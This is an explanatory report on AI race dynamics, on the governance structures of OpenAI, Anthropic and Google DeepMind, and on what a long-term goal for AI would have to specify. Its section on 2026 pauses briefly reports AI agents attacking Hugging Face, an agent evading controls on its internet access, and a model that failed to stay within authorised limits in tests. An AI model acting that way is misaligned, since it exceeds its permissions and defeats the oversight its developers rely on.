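How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its caution depends on its lead over the second, Δ. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety to more than Δ below the leader's, and this stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or lower, where *e* is enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 1, therefore takes only 30% of full precautions.

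For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is at its highest, the race is more dangerous if teams also know their rivals' capabilities than if each knows only its own, though this can reverse when μ and enmity are both low.

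The model shows that careful people can end up taking risks that all of them would rather avoid, but not that AI companies are in such a race. It assumes that there is a single winner and that safety precautions always slow development, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also doesn't require a profit motive, since two governments could be just as hostile to each other as two companies.

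### Pauses and delays in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how real companies behave. In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the model's prediction that a leader is cautious only as far as its lead allows. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos also fits the prediction. Stavros Gadinis, a business law specialist at Berkeley, told NPR that the company had held Mythos back for months "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack".

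OpenAI's conduct counts against a cruder version of the race claim, that competition makes stopping impossible. In July, a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent evaded controls on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close contest. But each followed a visible failure, when a company may stop to protect itself, so they don't show whether it would make the harder decision to hold back before anything goes wrong.

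In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for that kind of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, he argued, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He made three proposals, of which Anthropic committed itself only to the first: that every leading company give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement.

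Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI said that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. By the model's logic, outside evaluators would hurt if they told rivals how capable each company was. But they could also help by confirming that a rival was keeping its word, a possibility the model leaves out. NPR reports that Altman later told a New York Times conference that developers were in a race "in the fog of war", which he called bad. In the model, ignorance of rivals is often a protection, but its teams at least know how capable a typical rival is. A real company that lacks even this knowledge may assume the worst.

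In November, Anthropic slowed its AI development even though no incident had forced it to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several voluntary steps, including waiting at least six weeks before starting to train the company's next large model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, although smaller research projects continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones, a period that could grow.

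The delay may have done Anthropic little harm. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that outsiders never saw the original start date and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Holding back Mythos seems to have done more harm, since Amodei said that it probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Delay does therefore help rivals catch up, but this did not stop Anthropic from delaying or from raising a record sum on the stock market.

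Amodei thinks that competition can also reward caution. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. If he is right, precautions attract talent and customers, and the model's assumption that they are purely a handicap is wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so pushes its rivals to go faster too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. His evidence for the benefit is his own experience of recruitment, which outsiders cannot easily weigh against the acceleration.

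All these measures concern how quickly and safely companies build AI. Amodei says a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate about how AI is used, but a company that spends six weeks on security still has the same reasons to prefer Project A to Project B when it resumes development.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose limits on every leading developer, because voluntary action will not bind them all. Such a law would remove much of the penalty for caution among American companies. In the model's terms, it could lower the enmity between companies while leaving it high between governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace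 AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on advanced chips for China and insists that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States.

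## Company promises to benefit humanity and what enforces them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they work for the benefit of humanity. If those promises reliably guided the companies, AI would already have something like a long-term goal, even if nobody outside the companies had chosen it. A promise can reliably guide a company only if it is specific enough to break and somebody can act when the company breaks it.

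### Three missions compared

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Anthropic promises to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and Google DeepMind to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry.

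The wording of the missions differs in ways that could matter. OpenAI describes an outcome and says it will count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve that outcome, so in principle it could succeed even if a rival built AGI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind assume they will build advanced AI, so their missions give no guidance on whether to build it. Only Anthropic's mission mentions the long term.

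None of the three companies says what counts as a benefit or how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. Suppose a company could use its computing power either to run a cheap assistant for a billion office workers or for ten years of malaria research. It could defend either choice under any of these missions. The word "responsibly" rules out some conduct, but the company decides what is responsible.

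Some vagueness is sensible in a document meant to last for decades, because no board can list its future choices in advance. But the vagueness leaves outsiders little to measure a company against. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out that a public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profit. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of measurable and unmeasurable tasks suggests that managers will neglect the public benefit.

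### How a public benefit corporation works

OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose founding certificates name a specific public benefit. Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires directors to balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. The law sets no weights for the three and does not put the public benefit first.

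Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who give up profit. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this for La Nación with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

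Delaware law protects directors almost as well when they choose profit. They satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts, and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The law would protect a board from its shareholders if it rejected the invented software update that earned a social network 10 units and cost everyone else 25. It would probably also protect the board if it released the update after careful discussion. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that the legal form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

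Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty because the statute says that directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a product can still sue over the injury, but not on the grounds that the company abandoned its mission. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, and the law does not require an independent audit.

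Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring. At the $300 billion valuation given in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), 2% of the company was worth $6 billion. After the listing, a university or charity with $2 million of shares could sue. It would still have to persuade a court that the directors' decision fell outside their wide discretion, and it would have few precedents to rely on. The other listed public benefit corporations, which include the spectacles company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

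### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders thought this would let them develop safe and beneficial AGI "unencumbered by profit incentives", as the Future of Life Institute quotes them. An American charity has no owners, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. If they do not, a state attorney general can take them to court on the public's behalf, a form of enforcement that public benefit corporations lack.

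In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if the company became extraordinarily valuable, as it would if AGI remade the economy.

The nonprofit's control faced a severe test in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had not accused him of putting profit before safety, so the dispute was not directly between money and mission. But it showed that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board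 little control if the staff can leave with him. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's annual survey *Developments in the Law*, argues that protecting a mission from ordinary shareholders is not enough, because AI start-ups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on large technology companies' resources.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Invented figures show what this changed. Suppose investors had put in $1 billion under the 100-fold cap:

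| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if it does extremely well. This comparison simplifies the terms, since OpenAI expected to give later investors lower caps, and the Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The change also made it easier to raise money, and a 26% stake in a very large company can be worth more than full ownership of a small one. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit over the company's conversion, two law professors testified that the for-profit business had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit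 against OpenAI*.

The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which let it choose and remove nearly all the directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still keep this control. Bracy belongs to a coalition that opposes parts of the restructuring and wants fuller disclosure to investors.

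The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the conditions that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine charity and that the company's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The rule for directors is stricter than Delaware's balancing duty because it excludes investors' interests. A Foundation committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

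The rule has two weak points. Bracy notes that OpenAI's articles do not define a "safety and security" decision, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover something like the flattering GPT-4o update. The Foundation was also largely supervising itself when the restructuring took effect, because all but one of its directors sat on the company's board. OpenAI does face some outside scrutiny, as California's attorney general has told Bracy's coalition that an investigation into the company continues.

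The Foundation may also pursue its mission mainly by giving money away. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* describes the Foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to health programmes, disease research and AI resilience, and points to a growing separation between the business and the philanthropy. Grants on that scale could do enormous good, but they would not change what OpenAI builds, and OpenAI's promise was about AGI itself.

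### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders "stole a charity". *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring. OpenAI replied that a nonprofit board was still in charge and that its mission had not changed. It also said that Musk, who now owned a competitor, had once supported creating a for-profit arm.

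On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) notes that a separate antitrust question remained open.

Musk's case against OpenAI shows how weak private enforcement can be, though it reveals little about whether the company kept its promise. The jury found that Musk knew of the conduct in question by 2021, when OpenAI was worth a small fraction of what it is now. A donor who waits to see whether a gradual change becomes a betrayal may miss the deadline to sue.

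### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has added a second body to its corporate structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whom the company intends to be independent and to have no financial interest in its success. They hold a special share, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets them choose directors. The prospectus says that Class T directors will make up a majority of the board, but La Nación explains that the trust does not fully control one of those seats:

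| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Shareholders, among whom the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee must consent |

The founders will probably control that committee, according to La Nación. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, will sit on it. If the trust and the founders disagreed, each side could have three seats, and neither could fill the seventh without the other. Gadinis says that trustees who disagreed with management would have to make the effort to remove directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

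The founders' 50.1% comes from a single Class F share, which a majority of the seven controls. Four people can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote, however many shares public investors buy. This leaves the founders free to make decisions that investors dislike. The prospectus warns that the company may make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so investors who have read it will find it harder to complain later.

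Anthropic can also abolish the trust, though NPR reports that this requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over, say, delaying a model for more tests. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of the company's equity, so many would have a lot to lose from a delay. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the votes that employees receive through special Class E shares depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most say in such a dispute will often have given away part of what they would gain.

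When most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. thezvi expects the trust to run the company at that point, but describes it as suited to good governance rather than to AI safety. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if someone not committed to the mission acquired the trust's share.

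For now, Anthropic's structure protects its founders from investors far better than it protects the mission from the founders. Whether that is enough depends on the seven founders having sound judgment and keeping it while each holds shares worth more than $20 billion. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial temptation but does not help if they are sincerely wrong about what benefits humanity.

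### Alphabet, an ordinary corporation

Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. Its owner, Google's parent Alphabet, is a conventional company whose directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. They may spend money on a public purpose if they can connect it to the company's long-term interests, and courts rarely second-guess them. But no shareholder can sue them for neglecting DeepMind's mission, because that mission is not a legal purpose of the company.

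In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, and that Google had refused. Google's own promises have been no more binding. The company's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". In 2018 it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in 2025.

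Alphabet, a conventional company, paid for AlphaFold, so a company evidently does not need a special structure to do work that benefits the public. But Alphabet could stop supporting such work at any time, and it would have to explain the decision only to its shareholders.

### Do the structures change conduct?

Lévesque compares the business structures of the three companies with their conduct. She argues that they all start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the huge cost of training and running models, which forces the companies to raise money from investors who expect a return. On this account, a stock-market listing will weaken the mission further.

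OpenAI's history fits this explanation well. The company created a for-profit arm because it needed capital, and it removed the caps on investors' returns when it restructured. Anthropic's history fits less well. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it, so it did not depend heavily on its next investor. By the same reading, however, it had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, against $35 billion of revenue in the year to September. Anthropic can meet those commitments only by growing very fast, which puts more pressure on it than a shortage of cash does.

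Lévesque's conclusion is too strong if "any tensions" means every conflict, because Anthropic has turned down profitable work. The effect of a legal structure is also hard to judge, because there are only three companies to compare and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved as an ordinary company. ECGI, a European institute for research on corporate governance, published a summary of a working paper on the same kind of structure. The summary does not generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic, because two firms are too small a sample.

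In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announces her study, Lévesque points to two remedies that come with a listing. Shareholders can campaign for the mission from within, and securities law can penalise a listed company that misleads investors about what it does. The founders' majority at Anthropic limits the first remedy, since activists can embarrass management but not outvote it. The second punishes false statements rather than bad conduct, so it encourages careful wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, which also warns investors that the company may not achieve that purpose. Gadinis expects more from disclosure itself, because listed companies face many more questions and want investors to trust the answers.

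Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, but a legal duty would prevent a company from abolishing an inconvenient one. Companies would still choose the committee's members.

### The case for the companies, and for their investors

Anthropic argues in its defence that commercial success helps it serve its mission. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Anthropic's leaders argued in 2023 that a company cannot lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models. Dario Amodei later argued that safety also helps sales, because businesses want models they can understand and control. At the listing, which raised a record $81.3 billion, he said that a stronger financial position increased the company's resolve and that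 "we will not bend to either business nor political pressure".

This argument is partly convincing, since a laboratory without money cannot study the most capable models, and rivals have little reason to copy a company that fails. But if safe models always earned more, an ordinary corporation would build them too, without needing a trust or a public benefit clause. These arrangements matter only when safety and profit conflict, and the claim that safety sells does not address those cases.

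The prospectus contains such a conflict. According to thezvi, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Amodei says the industry must pace this same process. thezvi also read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but within weeks the company had announced a six-week delay.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the guardians of these missions have too much power. In a paper that Fortune (2026) describes, they warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which guardians harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business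 to a local firm that continued the sales. OpenAI's directors came close to a similar result in 2023, when their attempt to control the chief executive nearly sent the whole staff to Microsoft, which had no mission board.

According to Governance Intelligence, Fried and Reiter also object that the guardians are "self-appointed". This objection applies even if Anthropic's trustees are wise and disinterested, because nobody outside the company chose them to decide what benefits humanity, and the people affected cannot replace them. Stronger enforcement of the mission would hold the company more closely to its own idea of the public good, but the public would still have no part in forming that idea.

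### When public benefit becomes costly

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told La Nación that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Tallarita similarly argues that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case so far. The company resisted letting the American military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations broke down in February 2026, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security", which seriously threatened its business with public agencies and their contractors. Since 2024 Anthropic had supplied its models to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, whose software the military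 uses for targeting. Kreps asks how that serves humanity. But Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance when agreeing would have been easier and more profitable.

Holding back Claude Mythos was costly too, but Anthropic delayed the product rather than giving it up entirely. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public, while keeping the original for selected partners. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weaker evidence, because they followed security failures. Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause in the same month as its stand against the Pentagon, which is evidence on the other side.

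Both of Anthropic's decisions came before its listing, so they could not affect a public share price. They also did not test the trust's power. Gadinis says the trustees and founders agreed about holding back Mythos, and that this agreement made the delay possible. The trust's power will matter when the founders want to release a profitable model and the trustees do not, and no such dispute has yet become public.

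## What a long-term goal would have to state

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promise to benefit humanity, but even a promise to benefit all of humanity does not specify how to distribute the benefits. Suppose that in a world of 100 people, one AI policy would give ten people 100 units of benefit each and the other ninety nothing, while a second would give everyone 8 units. Someone who adds up the benefits would choose the first policy, which produces 1,000 units rather than 800, but someone who takes the word "all" literally would choose the second.

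If the ten winners shared their gains equally, all 100 people would have 10 each, and everyone would be better off than under the second policy. So starting out unequal does not by itself make the first policy wrong. But the mission does not require the winners to share, and if they keep everything, the other 90 people get nothing.

Distribution is one of eight matters that a goal has to settle before it can guide decisions of this kind.

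### Who counts

A long-term goal would have to state who should benefit from advanced AI. The narrowest plausible answer is everyone alive today, which includes many people who will never buy or use an AI product. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligence risks human extinction, she bears part of that risk, so in fairness she should also receive part of the benefit.

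Future people are harder to include. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel notes that an AI system serving only the preferences of living people would help future people only as far as the living care about them, and that this concern fades for distant generations. He thinks it better to recognise that future people have value in their own right, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that "people matter equally regardless of their temporal location".

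Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources humanity might eventually reach in space could support roughly 10³⁵ human lives. If a long-term goal counts each of those lives as much as one today, the 8 billion people now alive make almost no difference to the total, and a tiny increase in the chance of such a future could justify almost any sacrifice by them. The estimate is very speculative, but even a much smaller future population would outnumber the people alive today.

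A long-term goal must also specify whether creating more happy people is itself a benefit. An enormous population with modest lives could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives if we judge by total well-being, but it would be worse if we judge by the average. Economists who study long-term policy usually avoid this question by taking the size of the population as given. Anyone setting a goal for advanced AI has to answer it, because the possible outcomes include both extinction and a vast expansion of the population.

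Whether a long-term goal gives animals any weight may matter more than how much weight it gives them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and only slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming while society is poor, but restricts it once society is rich enough that the extra cost hardly matters. A planner who gives animals no weight never restricts it. This reasoning works only if cost is the main objection to helping animals, which may not be true of people who value farming or hunting for other reasons.

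AI systems might also come to have interests of their own. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computation that is morally wrong in itself, for example because it mistreats a digital mind that can suffer. Developers create large numbers of agents during training, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent can become before it might be sentient. A suffering program might have no voice or face to show its distress. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) leaves open whether a world with digital people would be better or worse than today's.

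Giving digital people a vote would raise another problem, because one of them could make thousands of copies of itself before an election. Bostrom and colleagues see three responses: denying digital people equal votes, restricting the creation of new ones, or accepting that political power will go to whoever can pay for copies. A goal could avoid this problem by protecting digital minds from suffering without giving them a vote, much as the law now protects animals.

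### What counts as a benefit

Gabriel lists six things with which developers could try to align an AI system:

| Target | What the system does | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or intend harm |
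| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may choose things that hurt me or other people |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | Something can be in my interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about values, and somebody has to choose among them |

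Many current systems rely on preferences; OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they can be misinformed, harmful or incomplete. Preferences are also hard to infer, since different motives can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts.

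Gabriel borrows another objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation. Suppose an AI system asks a woman who never went to school what she wants, and she asks only for a better cooking stove. A system designed to satisfy preferences would fully achieve its goal by providing the stove. One designed to promote well-being might offer her an education, but then somebody else has decided what is good for her.

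Sen's own approach partly solves this problem by measuring *capabilities*, the things that people are able to do and be. On this view, the woman benefits if she becomes able to study, whether or not she chooses to. Gabriel treats capabilities as part of well-being and argues that people disagree relatively little about the core elements of well-being, such as health, shelter, education and social relationships. But a goal would still have to specify which capabilities matter most when society cannot provide them all.

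Gabriel favours values, because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system might follow its user's intentions unless doing so would harm someone else. Principles can also cover rights, animals and the natural world. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI adapt to each other, also takes values as its main target.

As a goal for society, however, "values" is the least informative item on the list unless someone specifies which values. Gabriel gives three candidates: everyone's combined interests with priority to the worst off, the human understanding of virtue, and an ethic of mutual recognition and relationships. These could lead to very different uses of AI. His list also deals mainly with one person and one system. An assistant can try to do what its user means, but humanity has no single intention for a system to follow.

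### How the benefits are shared

Utilitarians would choose the first of the two policies at the start because its total is higher. *Prioritarians* give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, for example by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding up. If everyone starts from zero, the first policy then scores 10 × 10 = 100 and the second scores 100 × 2.83 = 283. Even a much weaker priority favors the second policy. If the planner raises each person's well-being to the power 0.9 instead, the scores are 631 and 650. Egalitarians think large gaps between people are bad in themselves, so they must compare people with one another rather than score each person separately.

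Gabriel applies a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. He suggests that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to benefit the least well off the most, and AI would not count as aligned with human values until it had helped the world's poorest people. Taken strictly, though, this would mean that one extra unit of benefit for the very poorest would outrank 50 for everyone else.

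A *guaranteed minimum* is a less demanding goal. Bostrom and colleagues argue that if AI makes the world extremely rich, a tiny share of its output could meet many goals that people now reject only because of the cost. They call willingness to give this share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. On this view, whether a super-rich state gives anything at all matters much more than whether it gives 0.1% or 10% of its income.

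They give the example of an annual income of $40,000 for every person, paid for with 5% of world output. At the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, this would cost $304 trillion a year, so output would have to grow to about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a smaller expansion, in which AI raises world output about tenfold to $750 trillion a year. The same guarantee would then take about 40% of world output. Few people would call that a small act of generosity, so a goal that depends on generosity being cheap also needs a rule for the years before the world becomes so rich.

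A long-term goal would have to cover how power is shared, as well as money. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. If everyone had a comfortable income but one company made all the important decisions, the world would meet a minimum standard for income but not for power.

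### How far ahead to look

The discount rate that a private investor uses to calculate present value reflects what the investor could earn elsewhere. A society needs moral reasons for its rate as well, because the people who pay for a long-term project and the people who benefit may never be alive at the same time. Economists often set out these reasons in the Ramsey equation, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

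r = δ + ηg

- *r* is the discount rate on goods, such as food or income.
- *δ* is the *rate of pure time preference*, which marks down well-being itself merely because it comes later.
- *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- *η* describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

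The equation separates two reasons to discount future goods. The term *ηg* discounts them because future people will probably be richer, while *δ* would apply even if future people were no richer than people today.

The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate change. In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for immediate and deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, whose work had supported modest cuts that grew over time, objected to its discounting. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, compares the values that each economist used:

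| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of 100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2007 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 24.9 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 0.8 |

A benefit a century away is therefore worth over 30 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

The Stern Review argued that the only good reason to give future people's well-being less weight is that they might never exist, and it set δ at 0.1% to reflect that risk. The main argument for this view is impartiality, since curing a headache seems equally good in any year. Greaves also describes an argument by Tyler Cowen, in which a woman named Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected, yet a planner with a positive δ might call the later life the worse outcome.

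Kenneth Arrow defended discounting later well-being because complete impartiality between generations could demand too much of people alive now. He calculated that, under assumptions that seem plausible, impartiality would require them to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer. Critics reply that people may have a right to favour themselves and their own generation, but that this does not make later well-being less valuable.

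Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested the Stern Review's assumptions by imagining a flaw in the climate that would cut world output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards. He calculated that the review's method would justify spending 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He also pointed out that under the review's projections, average consumption per person would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage, so poorer people would be making sacrifices for much richer ones.

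This is a strong objection to Stern's combination of numbers, but it doesn't refute impartiality between generations. Nordhaus ran his climate model three times. With a δ that started at 3%, the best carbon price was about $17 a ton. With δ at 0.1% and η still at 1, it was $159. When he kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, to match actual interest rates and saving, the price fell to about $20. A planner can therefore treat generations equally and still decline to take much from a poorer present generation to benefit richer future ones. *Close to zero* (2006), a post on the blog Crooked Timber that responds to Stern's critics, also identifies η as the important number.

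The disagreement is also about whether markets are evidence about ethics. Nordhaus wanted δ and η to fit the returns people earn and how much they save. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues, using a different theory of economic growth, that this method gives society's planner the preferences of capitalists. Future people cannot lend or borrow in today's markets, so interest rates show at best how much living people care about them.

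If AI greatly speeds up growth, *η* and *δ* will matter for different decisions. With growth of 10% a year and *η* at 1.5, the discount rate on goods would be 15% even if *δ* were zero. That would be a strong reason to spend AI's early gains on people who are poor now rather than saving those gains for much richer descendants. But the Ramsey equation applies only to small changes in consumption, so it does not cover extinction, which would prevent future people from existing at all.

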